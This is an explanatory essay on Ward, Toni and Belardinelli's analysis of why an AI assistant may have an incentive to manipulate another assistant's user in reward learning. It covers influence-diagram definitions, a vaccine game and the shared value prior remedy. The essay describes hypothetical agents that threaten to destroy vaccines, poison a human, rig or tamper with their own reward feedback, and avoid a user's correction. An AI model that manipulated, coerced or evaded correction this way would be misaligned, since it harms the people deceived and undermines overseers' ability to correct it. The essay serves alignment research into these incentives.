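# Ward, Toni and Belardinelli on AI agents' incentives to manipulate human feedback

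## How one AI agent could change what another learns from its user

In May 2022, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, three computer scientists at Imperial College London, argued that an AI assistant may have an incentive to manipulate another assistant's user. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes several people, each with an assistant that has to work out what its user wants from what the user does. If one assistant changes how another's user behaves, it changes the goal the other assistant learns, and therefore what that assistant does. The three-page paper supports the claim with a short argument and a worked example, but no experiment.

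### Learning a reward from a person

The setting is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. A reward function sets the reward for each outcome. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it has observed. When the goal is to win at Go, a programmer can write the reward function in one line. Most of what people want from a machine is harder to write down, and small mistakes matter. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over.

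In reward learning, designers address this difficulty by leaving the reward function open and having the agent infer it from human feedback or behaviour. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators judge a model's responses and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF and its variants as part of the dominant approach to training general AI assistants.

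Ward and colleagues use a more idealised version, the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and at each step both receive the same reward,

r = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is a parameter that encodes what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot has only a prior probability distribution over the possible values, plus whatever it can gather from watching the human act. Its aim stays fixed throughout, namely to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. (A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to fetch coffee. It should not start wanting coffee.)

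An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why a human's action counts as evidence of what the human wants. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, so the human wants paperclips if θ is near 1 and staples if it is near 0. At first the robot treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose it knows that the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when θ is above 2/3. If the human makes two staples, the robot can infer that θ is below 1/3. It then does best by acting as if θ were 1/6, the average of the remaining values. At that value 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth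 15, so the robot makes staples.

The human has a reason to choose an action that informs the robot well. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, and making two staples would bring 1.02 against 1 for one of each. But a robot that takes the choice as a plain statement of preference would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9 to this person, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person therefore does better to make one of each and give up the 0.02. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, although an exact tie in preference occurs only at 0.5. The robot's inference depends on the human's action reflecting θ. If something else produced the action, the robot would draw the same conclusion and be wrong.

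### Steering one's own teacher

Earlier work on this weakness dealt with a single agent and its own human. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it, which makes the human's feedback one more thing for the agent to optimise. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and learns nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. If the parents are instead certain to agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact that already held. The process is then uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends on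 the environment and not on the agent's policy.

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the example on a grid of twelve squares. The agent can walk north to a pile of money or south to a stethoscope, and each move lowers its reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would say doctor, and the agent can predict this. The trained agent never asks them. Until it gets an answer, its reward function is an even mixture of the two careers' reward functions, which gives 5 for the money. Asking either parent would change it to the doctor's reward function. So the agent goes straight to the money and gets a nominal reward of 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, which they treat as the correct one here, its reward is −0.1.

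*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats this as one form of reward tampering, which is any inappropriate influence by an agent on the process that produces its rewards. Feedback tampering is the form that works through the training or updating of the reward function. In the paper's grid example, an agent should gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it observes sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

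The assistance game largely removes this incentive. The robot's score depends on the true θ and not on what the human says about it, so a robot that fools its human gains nothing and makes its own source of information less reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, where a response that fools the annotators can score as highly as one that helps them. Everitt and colleagues show that the only reason an agent of this type can have to influence the user's data is to make them more informative about the intended reward, provided two conditions hold. The data must not directly affect the state of the world or the rewards, and what the user wants must not itself influence how the world changes. They add that this is not wholly reassuring, because an agent could get more information by forcefully interrogating its user.

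### From one agent to two

These results concern an agent and its own human. Now add a second pair. Call one agent M, for manipulator, and the other T, for target, and give each a human of its own. Ward and colleagues' argument takes four steps:

1. M's reward depends partly on what T does.
2. What T does depends on the reward function that T has learned.
3. The reward function that T learns depends on how T's human acts.
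4. M can therefore raise its own reward by influencing T's human.

Adding a second human and robot to the office-supplies example shows how much this can matter. Let T's human have θ = 0.1, a strong preference for staples. Left alone, this person makes two staples, T makes 90 more, and T's output is worth 81 to them. If M keeps the person from making anything, T relies on its prior, acts as though θ were 1/2 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50. If M gets the person to make two paperclips, T makes 90 paperclips, worth 9. Now let M's human have θ = 0.9 and benefit from supplies no matter who makes them. For that person, the same three outcomes are worth 9, 50 and 81. M can change the outcome by influencing T's human while T is observing them, without touching T's code or factory.

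Each step can fail. The first fails if the agents operate in separate worlds, and it doesn't matter if the two humans want the same thing, because M then gains nothing from changing T. The second and third require that T is still learning when M can act. This is true in an assistance game. It is less clear for systems trained in the usual way, where, as Armstrong and colleagues observe, learning a reward function and optimising for it typically happen at different stages. M would then have to reach the annotators before training ended, or wait for the next round. The last step requires that M can influence the human and that manipulation is worth more to M than the alternatives, including leaving the person alone and watching. Ward and colleagues mostly write that agents "may" have such incentives, which the argument supports. They also write that manipulation "naturally arises as a successful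 strategy" as assistants come to work alongside people with complex goals. The argument doesn't establish this stronger claim, because each of its four steps holds only under certain conditions.

In an assistance game, θ strictly describes what T's human wants, and M does not change it. The person in the example still prefers staples. M changes the person's action, and through it T's estimate of θ. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's description of agents manipulating one another's reward functions therefore needs to be read with care.

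M's own goal also stays the same, unlike in reward tampering. The child who picks a parent, or the agent that switches on payment for rocks, ends up with a goal that its designers did not intend, which can fairly be called a failure to learn. M may have learned its human's wishes perfectly and be serving them well, while the loss falls on another agent's user. Better alignment between each assistant and its own user, which the assistance game offers, therefore does not by itself remove the incentive.

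The safeguards from the single-agent literature do not carry over either. Armstrong and colleagues define an uninfluenceable process by reference to the learning agent's own policy and treat everything else as environment. Because M is part of T's environment, T's learning process can meet the definition even while M determines what the evidence looks like. The result of Everitt and colleagues protects data that M uses to learn about its own reward. This includes the actions of T's human only if they tell M something about what its own human wants, as the shared value prior proposed by Ward and colleagues assumes. T may also be badly placed to notice M's influence. Everitt and colleagues point out that a designer has to specify in advance how a user's actions relate to the user's wishes, and that the usual choice, a roughly rational user pursuing the intended task, does not describe data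 that the learning agent has corrupted. The same problem arises when another agent has corrupted the data.

The closest precedent in the earlier work is Everitt and colleagues' case of an agent dealing with its own future self. The agent judges the future by its present reward function but knows that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. It may therefore have an incentive to control the later reward function. In the rocks and diamonds example, the agent avoids the user to prevent correction and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues draw the earlier and later agents as separate players. Replacing the later self with a different agent that has a different user gives a problem close to the one Ward and colleagues describe.

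### Four versions of the text

The idea went through at least four versions in ten months, and they differ enough that it matters which one a claim comes from. The earliest is *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2021), a set of slides dated 12 July 2021. The slides state and define the problem but contain no remedy or worked example. The definitions use influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what causes what and what each decision-maker observes. The formal statement traces a path from M's decision through T's human and then T to M's reward.

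Ward then took the work to the Cooperative AI workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, on 14 December 2021. The programme from Cooperative AI (2021) lists the paper under Ward's name alone. The workshop accepted submissions of up to eight pages and planned to make them public as non-archival reports, but searches for this paper find only its title, not the full text. On the Future of Life Institute's profile page *Francis Rhys Ward*, Ward mentions a single paper that both the workshop and the 2022 conference accepted, so the workshop paper is probably a longer version of the three-page paper.

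On 3 April 2022, Ward posted a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, under the same title as the conference paper (Ward, 2022). Ward calls the summary informal and leaves out most of the equations. It defines a manipulation incentive in words, adds a worked example about vaccines and proposes the shared value prior. It also contains a theorem that appears in neither the slides nor the conference paper. Under the theorem, if M can make T's human behave in any way at all, and the behaviour M induces does not vary with what the person wants, then an observer can learn nothing about the person's wishes from that behaviour. The theorem is numbered 5.6, which does not fit the post's numbering, and Ward may have carried the number over from the workshop paper.

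The version that people cite is the extended abstract Ward wrote with Toni and Belardinelli for AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems held online from 9 to 13 May 2022. The abstract contains the four-step argument, the vaccine example with its reward formula, the shared value prior with a numerical threshold, and a list of the remedy's drawbacks. Its diagrams are informal, and it doesn't define an incentive to manipulate. The slides and the forum post do, but their definitions differ.

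## Defining an incentive to manipulate with influence diagrams

Ward's slides and forum post both use influence diagrams to define an incentive to manipulate. Ward cites *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* by Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) for the diagrams. *Agent Incentives* by Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) includes much of that paper and is a fuller treatment. It is separate from the paper on reward tampering. The 2020 paper and *Agent Incentives* both deal with a single agent making a single decision.

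### One agent, one decision

A causal influence diagram has three types of node. Chance nodes represent facts about the world, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent what the agent tries to maximise. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable affects another. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent observes the variable before it chooses. The arrows cannot form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

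Everitt and colleagues use the example of an algorithm that recommends posts to a user and gets utility from clicks. The algorithm observes a model of the user's initial opinions and picks posts, which may change those opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and on the user's later opinions.

A variable has value of information if the agent can get more expected utility by observing it before acting, which the diagram represents as an information link from the variable to the decision, than it can without that link. Sometimes the graph alone shows that the link wouldn't help, because the agent's other observations already provide all the relevant information the variable could. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, which affects the quality of their education and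 therefore their grade. Gender affects none of these, so the predictor gains from seeing the school but not from seeing gender.

There is a response incentive over a variable if every optimal policy makes the decision depend on it, even indirectly. The predictor never sees an applicant's race, but a different race might have led to a different school, and so to a different prediction. There can therefore be a response incentive over race, even though a predictor that knows the school would gain nothing from also learning race. If the university hides the school from the predictor, the response incentive disappears and race acquires value of information. In reward learning, a person's wishes are similar to race when the predictor sees the school, because the assistant can't see them but its decisions should depend on them.

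Control is harder to define, because an agent may wish to control things it can't reach. A chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, as Carey and colleagues point out, even if it had no way to bring that about. A control incentive (an "instrumental control incentive" in *Agent Incentives*) therefore requires that the agent's own decision can change the variable. It exists over a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some observation o that can occur and some alternative decision d for which

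E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o].

The right side is the utility the agent expects from its optimal policy. The left side is the utility it would expect if it made the same choice but X took the value it would have had under d. Comparing the two isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through X.

In an invented example, a recommender can show a political post, which makes the user angry, or an apolitical one, which leaves the user calm. An angry user clicks on the political post 70% of the time and a calm user 40% of the time. The apolitical post gets clicks 50% of the time, so the best policy is to show the political one. If the user saw the political post but had the opinions that the apolitical post would have left them with, they would be calm and the click rate would fall from 70% to 40%. The recommender therefore has a control incentive over the user's opinions. If calm users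 also clicked on the political post 70% of the time, the rate would not change and there would be no control incentive.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits a control incentive over X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node U:

D → … → X → … → U.

In the recommender's diagram, such a path runs from the posts through the user's changed opinions to the clicks. No path runs from the posts to the opinions the user started with, so the recommender has no control incentive over those. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one choice of numbers produces it. Both sets of click rates above fit the same diagram, but only one produces the incentive. The result is more useful for ruling the incentive out, since no choice of numbers can produce it without such a path.

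Designers can use this to remove an incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, rather than for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, though the recommender still has a reason to show posts the user would like. The model has to predict clicks by the user as they were at the start. If it has also learned how earlier posts change people, the incentive returns.

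### Diagrams with several players

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended influence diagrams to games. The node types stay the same, but each decision and utility node belongs to one of the players. In their example, Alice can build a patio, which would be worth more if her neighbour Bob's tree didn't block the sea view, and she can poison the tree. Bob can't see whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who makes it less likely to die. Bob's decision therefore has an information link from the tree's health but none from Alice's decision about poisoning it.

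A player's policy is a best response if no other policy would give that player more expected utility, given the other players' policies. At a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response. The diagram gives only the structure of the game, and finding an equilibrium also requires the possible values, probabilities and payoffs. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) call a diagram with these added a multi-agent influence model.

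Their example resembles reward learning. A worker knows whether they are hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A hiring algorithm observes whether they went, but not their temperament, which is what the employer cares about. In Ward's diagram of reward learning, θ replaces temperament and has an information link to the human's decision but not to the assistant's. The human and assistant share a reward node, so they have no conflict of interest, unlike the worker and the employer.

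In this diagram the human has a control incentive over the assistant's decision, because a path runs from the human's action through the assistant's action to the reward. Reward learning depends on this incentive. The person in the office-supplies example who made one of each item, despite slightly preferring staples, was influencing the robot's decision in this way. Since a control incentive over another player can be harmless, a definition of manipulation has to require more than a control incentive.

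### The 2021 definition

In the slides, Ward gives M a manipulation incentive over T's decision if two conditions hold:

1. M has a control incentive over T's decision, so that a path runs D_M → D_T → R_M.
2. M can influence T's reward, so that a path runs D_M → R_T.

D stands for a player's decision and R for its reward. When each agent has a human to learn from, the first path becomes

D_M → D_H → D_T → R_M,

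where D_H is the action of T's human. This is the four-step argument as a graph, and the second condition carries over unchanged.

If any arrow in the longer path is missing, M has no incentive to influence T's human in order to change what T learns, whatever the numbers are. The recommender's designers could break the path by changing what the algorithm was rewarded for, but that method is of little help here. In an assistance game, M's reward is by definition what M's human wants. If M's human cares what T produces, a designer can't remove the last arrow without giving M a different goal from its human's.

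Ward presents the definition as equivalent to a pattern in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* by Pfeffer and Gal (2007). Pfeffer and Gal ask when a player has any reason to care which action it takes, and find four patterns of paths that cover every case, provided that players ignore distinctions that make no difference. Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, summarise them:

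- **Direct effect:** a player affects its own utility without going through anyone else's decision.
- **Manipulation:** a player gets another to act in its favour by affecting that other player's utility.
- **Signalling:** a player has information that matters to another and can convey it through its actions.
- **Revealing–denying:** a player controls whether another gets to find something out.

Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, give a procedure for detecting the manipulation pattern. It requires a path from the manipulator's decision to the target's utility that does not pass through the target's decision. Ward's second condition also involves a path, but the slides leave open whether that path can pass through the target's decision, so it is unclear whether Ward's version is equivalent.

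A card game from Antos and Pfeffer's earlier paper shows that this matters. Player A sees a card, which is equally likely to be H, M or L, and sends player B a message about it. B wins $30 for guessing the card. A gets $10, $5 or $1 if B guesses H, M or L, whatever the card is. The game also has a third player, who doesn't affect the point. Antos and Pfeffer find no reasoning pattern for A. A's payoff doesn't depend on the card, so B has no reason to believe the message. Yet paths run from A's message through B's guess to both players' payoffs. If Ward's second path may pass through the target's decision, A has a manipulation incentive over B, and the definitions are not equivalent.

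The stricter condition restores the match on this point, but it also excludes what most people would probably think of first as manipulation. If M lies to T's human, who then acts differently, and M affects T's reward in no other way, the lie no longer counts. In Pfeffer and Gal's scheme it belongs with signalling or revealing–denying, if it fits any pattern. Threats and bribes still count as manipulation because they change what the target stands to gain or lose.

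On either reading, the 2021 definition does not require harm. An employer who offers a bonus for overtime satisfies both conditions, because the offer affects what the employee does, which benefits the employer, and the bonus affects the employee's own utility. Yet both may be happy with the arrangement. This is a problem for a definition meant to identify behaviour that designers should prevent, though not for Pfeffer and Gal, who use "manipulation" as a technical label for a way of reasoning.

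### The 2022 definition

Ward's forum post adds the missing requirement of harm and replaces the paths with a comparison between what happens and what would have happened. At a Nash equilibrium, M has an influence incentive over a variable if the variable would have been different had M played a non-optimal policy, no matter which best responses the other players chose. M has a manipulation incentive if it has an influence incentive over a target's action and the influence lowers the target's utility. If the influence raises the target's utility, M has a cooperation incentive instead. Under these definitions, the bonus counts as cooperation, which seems right.

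However, Ward's definition of an influence incentive is broader in another respect, because it deliberately includes side effects. Everitt and colleagues deliberately leave these out of control incentives. Under their definition, an agent has no control incentive over a variable that doesn't affect its utility, even if every optimal policy happens to change it. Suppose M runs noisy machines all night because that maximises its output. The noise keeps T's human awake, and the next morning this person picks the wrong supplies. M gains nothing from the mistake, but it has an influence incentive over the person's action and, since the person is worse off, a manipulation incentive too. A regulator might want to know about the noise, but it isn't what people ordinarily mean by manipulation.

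The case of Alice and Bob is stranger. Suppose that at equilibrium Alice poisons the tree, and Bob sees it getting sick and calls the doctor. If she had left the tree alone, it would have stayed healthy and he would have had no reason to call. Bob has lost money and perhaps a tree. By the 2022 definition, Alice has an incentive to manipulate Bob into calling a tree doctor, even though she hopes he won't. The 2021 version gives the same result, because the doctor's visit affects Alice's view and the poison affects Bob's tree directly. The inequality that defines a control incentive requires only a difference, so it also holds when the agent would have preferred the opposite change.

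Ordinary competition seems to qualify as well. If a bakery cuts its prices and the one across the road has to follow, the first has changed the second's action and reduced its profits. Neither of Ward's definitions mentions deception, pressure or anything else about how the influence works. By the 2022 definition, talking someone into a bad deal with honest arguments is manipulation, and tricking them for their own good is cooperation. Philosophers usually start with how the influence works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses what distinguishes manipulation from other influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and whether manipulation is always immoral.

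The post also does not specify what "lower" utility is lower than. In the office-supplies example, if M keeps T's human from making anything, the human is worse off than if M had stayed away, but better off than if M had got them to make paperclips. M's act therefore counts as manipulation under the first comparison and cooperation under the second.

The definition of an influence incentive is ambiguous, because "a non-optimal policy" could mean at least one such policy or every one. If the person's action must differ under every non-optimal policy, even the central case doesn't count as an influence incentive. M could block T's human exactly as before but do its own work badly. That policy would be non-optimal, yet the person's action would be unchanged. If one policy is enough, an assistant that leaves people alone has an influence incentive over anyone it could have harassed. Those people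 are better off than if it had harassed them, so it would even have a cooperation incentive. The natural fix is to specify the alternative, for instance that M does nothing to T's human, and to measure both the change in the action and the harm against it.

Such a definition also needs a theory of what "would have happened" in a game, where the other players may change their policies in response to M's. Ordinary multi-agent influence diagrams do not provide one, because their arrows need not be causal. *Causality and strategic reasoning* (Fox, 2024) extends them to causal games, defines interventions and counterfactuals in these games, and gives a way to show how one player's decision rule depends on another's.

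### What a graph cannot settle

The theorems in *Agent Incentives* cover a single decision, but two humans and two assistants make at least four. Fixing everyone's policy except M's turns the other decision nodes into chance nodes, as Hammond and colleagues explain. This leaves M with a single-agent problem, and the path criterion applies if M makes only one decision. There is still no incentive without a path, but a path guarantees only that some parameter values produce the incentive. Those values might have T's human respond to M in a way that no sensible person would, whereas in a game the humans' and assistants' policies must also be best responses.

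Pfeffer and Gal's result is better suited to this because it concerns games. They show that whenever one of their patterns is present, some parameter values make the player care about its decision. The claimed equivalence matters because, if it held, Ward could rely on their theorem. The same division appears in Causal Incentives' *Causal Influence Diagram library*, a Python package that analyses incentives in single-decision diagrams and reasoning patterns in multi-agent ones.

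Pfeffer and Gal's guarantee is also about what is possible. Conversely, an agent with no reasoning pattern can still steer another agent. In the card game, A has no reasoning pattern, but one equilibrium has A always saying H and B always believing it. A then gets $10 every time, compared with an average of about $5.33 if B guesses at random. B guesses correctly a third of the time either way. Pfeffer and Gal's assumption rules this equilibrium out because B is responding to a message that carries no information.

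The most serious limit concerns the strength of incentives. Everitt and colleagues concede that their graphical results cannot show which of two incentives is stronger. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's proposed remedy, the shared value prior, depends on exactly that. If M assumes that all humans want similar things, then watching T's human helps M learn what its own human wants. M will manipulate, they write, if doing so is "more valuable than observing what this action would have been". Write V_influence for the most reward M can expect if it interferes with T's human, and V_observe for the most it can expect if it leaves this person alone, watches and then acts. M interferes when

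V_influence > V_observe.

The shared value prior is supposed to raise the right-hand side. It doesn't remove the path from M through T's human to M's reward, so by the path criterion the diagram admits a control incentive with or without the prior.

The graph may also fail to show the benefit of watching. If M has a single reward node that depends on what T makes, and M must act before seeing T's output, the action of T's human could help M predict that output even without a shared prior. The diagram then admits value of information with or without the shared prior. Timing is also a problem. An agent can't observe the result of a choice before making it, so Everitt and colleagues define value of information only for variables that the decision does not affect. M therefore needs two decisions, one about whether to interfere and a later one about what to make, which again takes the problem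 outside the single-decision theorems.

Settling the comparison requires a model with probabilities and payoffs. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines a measure of how much of an action's effect on the outcome passes through other agents, and gives a method for estimating a counterfactual version of it. This could quantify how much M's interference changes the outcome through T's human and T's agent. V_observe would need a separate calculation, because it depends on how uncertain M is about its own human and how much it can learn from T's human.

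## The vaccine game and the assumption that people's values are similar

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli use one game to illustrate both the incentive to manipulate and their remedy. Two people are living through a pandemic, and each has an AI agent that can make two types of vaccine. Each person shares with their agent the reward function

R = θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of type 1 and type 2 vaccines, and θ is the weight the person puts on type 1. Apart from the product, this is the reward from the office-supplies example. Each human names the type they prefer, and each agent then has the same choice as the robot there, 90 of one type or 50 of each.

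Ward and colleagues also let M commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines. T's human does best by giving in, so T gets no truthful feedback. In Ward's forum post, M instead poisons T's human, who then gives no feedback at all.

### What M gains

Neither text gives payoffs, so the figures below are new calculations from the reward formula. They assume each agent makes its own batch and both batches count for both humans. Let M's human have θ = 0.8 and T's human θ = 0.2. If both name their preferred type honestly, M makes 90 of type 1, T makes 90 of type 2, and each human gets 90.

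Now suppose M threatens to destroy everything unless T's human asks for type 1. If T's human gives in and T takes the request at face value, the two agents make 180 of type 1, worth 144 to M's human and 36 to T's. If T's human refuses and M carries out the threat, everyone gets 0, so T's human gives in. M would lose its own human's 90 by carrying out the threat, so the example works only if M can commit to the threat in advance.

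Poisoning brings M less. With no feedback, T treats every θ as equally likely and makes 50 of each. Together with M's 90, that is worth 122 to M's human and 68 to T's. (The formula counts only vaccines, so the poisoning itself costs nobody anything.)

The 144 also depends on T not understanding what has happened. In the post, every player observes all the others' actions, so T could know about the threat. If T knows that its human would have asked for type 1 whatever they wanted, it should ignore the request and make 50 of each, and M's human gets 122 again. T can do better still if it knows that M threatens only people who want type 2, because the threat then reveals what T's human wants.

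### How the shared value prior changes the game

In the game, the shared value prior (SVP), the assumption that all humans want similar things, takes the form

|θ_M − θ_T| < ε,

where θ_M and θ_T belong to M's human and T's human, and ε is small. Ward and colleagues write that manipulation stops being optimal if M adopts the prior with ε no greater than 1/18. They don't derive this number, but it follows from the batch sizes. Ninety of type 1 are worth 90θ, while 50 of each are worth 50 whatever θ is. Ninety of type 1 are therefore better only if θ is above 5/9, and 90 of type 2 only if it is below 4/9. Both thresholds lie 1/18 away from one half. If two people name different types, their values lie on opposite sides of one half. If those values also differ by less than 1/18, both must lie between 4/9 and 5/9, where 50 of each is best for both people.

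M can use the request from T's human to learn how strong its own human's preference is. When M's human asks for type 1, the preference for it could be anything from slight to overwhelming. If T's human then asks for type 2, an M that uses the prior can infer that its own human's preference is slight.

Suppose θ_M = 0.52, θ_T = 0.48, and both agents use the prior. If both humans are honest, each agent makes 50 of each type, and each human gets 100. If M forces T's human to ask for type 1, both agents make 90 of type 1, and M's human gets 0.52 × 180 = 93.6. M could raise this to 96.8 by making 50 of each itself while T makes 90 of type 1, but that is still less than 100. Without the prior, M's human would get 90 from honesty and 93.6 from the threat, so the prior reverses which is better.

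The bound of 1/18 guarantees that 50 of each is best for every pair of values the prior allows. This is stricter than necessary for an agent that maximises its expected reward. If the agent treats all the allowed pairs as equally likely, then after two conflicting requests it should expect its own human's θ to be ε/3 away from one half, so 50 of each is best on average for any ε up to 1/6.

A more serious difficulty is that much of the benefit comes from T's use of the prior. If only M uses it, M makes 50 of each type, but T still makes 90 of type 2. Honesty then gives M's human 93.2, slightly less than the 93.6 from the threat. On these assumptions, M's adoption of the prior doesn't reliably make manipulation the worse option, contrary to what Ward and colleagues write. It clearly does so only when T adopts the prior too.

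### Whether designers would want it

Ward and colleagues argue that designers have a selfish reason to adopt the prior, because an agent that learns more about its reward can earn more of it. The forum post adds the condition "if it is indeed correct", which the conference paper omits. The table shows how much depends on that condition. Each cell gives the rewards of M's human and T's human, in that order, when nobody manipulates anyone.

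| Agents using the prior | θ = 0.8 and 0.2 | θ = 0.52 and 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90, 90 | 90, 90 |
| Only M | 68, 122 | 93.2, 96.8 |
| Only T | 122, 68 | 96.8, 93.2 |
| Both | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |

In the right-hand column the prior is true, and each designer gains by adopting it whatever the other does. In the left-hand column, where the prior is false, M receives two conflicting requests, wrongly infers that its human hardly cares which type it makes, and switches to making 50 of each. If T doesn't use the prior, the payoff to M's human falls from 90 to 68 and the payoff to T's human rises to 122. Both humans would be better off if both agents used the prior than if neither did, but each designer does better by leaving it out, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the selfish argument for adopting the prior fails here.

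M would also have trouble discovering the mistake. The formal version of the prior gives no probability to differences of ε or more, so an agent that holds to it can't learn that people differ by that much. In the game the humans only name a type, and no combination of answers could reveal the error. Ward and colleagues do list a false prior as one drawback of their proposal, saying that misperception could lead to coordination failures.

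The prior can also make T easier to exploit. Suppose T uses it and M poisons T's human. T now has only the request from M's human, which it treats as good evidence of what its own human wants, so it makes 90 of type 1. With values of 0.8 and 0.2, M's human gets 144 from the poisoning, up from 122 when T doesn't use the prior.

### How similar people's values are

Ward and colleagues call the prior realistic "in open-ended and general domains" and cite one work of psychology and two on AI alignment, all of which give it limited support. The psychology work is a book about why politics and religion divide people. It argues that morality has several foundations and that people on the left and right rely on different ones. In the game, θ is the weight someone gives to one good over another, so people could care about all the same things and still violate the prior.

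The philosopher Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) gives their case more support on one point. Gabriel considers disagreement about human well-being relatively narrow, since most people accept that well-being includes things like health, security and social relationships. But when proposing ways to choose the principles AI should follow, Gabriel assumes that people hold "reasonable and contrasting beliefs about value".

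The other alignment work, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), studies shared judgements but selects for them. They built a set of more than 130,000 examples to test whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgements. Several people labelled each example, and the team discarded examples with low agreement. For the commonsense part, they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Their contributors were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. These choices are sensible for a test that needs clear answers. The resulting dataset shows that people agree about many cases, but it can't show how much they agree overall.

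Later surveys have looked for differences in people's values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, participants chose among four responses. One was balanced, two expressed opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones, and the fourth was a model's default answer. In every country a substantial share of people fell clearly on one side or another, although the scores, averaged over each person's choices, clustered around "balanced". The clustering alone might seem to favour the prior, since a θ near one half makes 50 of each the right choice.

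Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed written descriptions by 1,500 people from 75 countries of how an AI model should behave. Fewer than a quarter asked for any given value, except truthfulness, which 49% requested. Those people meant different things by truthfulness, with some wanting sourced claims, others expert opinion and others unpopular views. The answers averaged 40 words, so someone who left out a value may still hold it. Direct disagreement is better evidence against the prior that people's values are similar. Some respondents wanted a model to behave like a human or to have guardrails, and others objected to those things.

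Neither survey measures anything that translates directly into θ, but the prior in the vaccine game is strong. If people's values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two people chosen at random would differ by less than 1/18 only about 11% of the time. A weaker prior, on which people's values are only correlated, would be easier to defend. It would also make T's human less informative, so M would have less reason to leave that person alone.

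Even if the humans had identical values, M could still gain by misleading T. In the game, both humans benefit from every vaccine no matter who receives it. Suppose instead that each wants vaccines for their own town. They could have the same θ and still compete for every dose, so M would have a reason to mislead T about where to send them.

### Incentives that remain

The other drawbacks that Ward and colleagues list would apply even if the prior were true. One is that manipulation can itself be informative. The forum post gives the example of a threat, where the target's response may reveal what they want. The threat in the vaccine game is too severe for this, because anyone with θ above 0 prefers giving in to losing everything. Suppose M threatened to destroy only half the vaccines, and neither agent used the prior. T's human would get 45 by refusing and 180θ by giving in. Only people with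 θ above 1/4 would give in, so M would learn something about T's human while manipulating them. If M did use the prior, it would also learn about its own human, without having to refrain from manipulating T's.

Ward and colleagues also warn that M might treat T's human as an "information pump" and interrogate them. This danger comes from the prior that people's values are similar, which lets M learn about its own reward from T's human. Everitt and colleagues had raised the same worry about an agent and its own user.

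Another drawback is that M has less to learn from T's human as it becomes sure of its own human's wishes. In a comment on the forum post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked whether this made the prior "a temporary solution at best". Shah argued that the agent will start manipulating once it has learned as much as it can about its reward. Shah was already wary of building in assumptions that might be false, and thought it particularly bad to do so for a temporary benefit.

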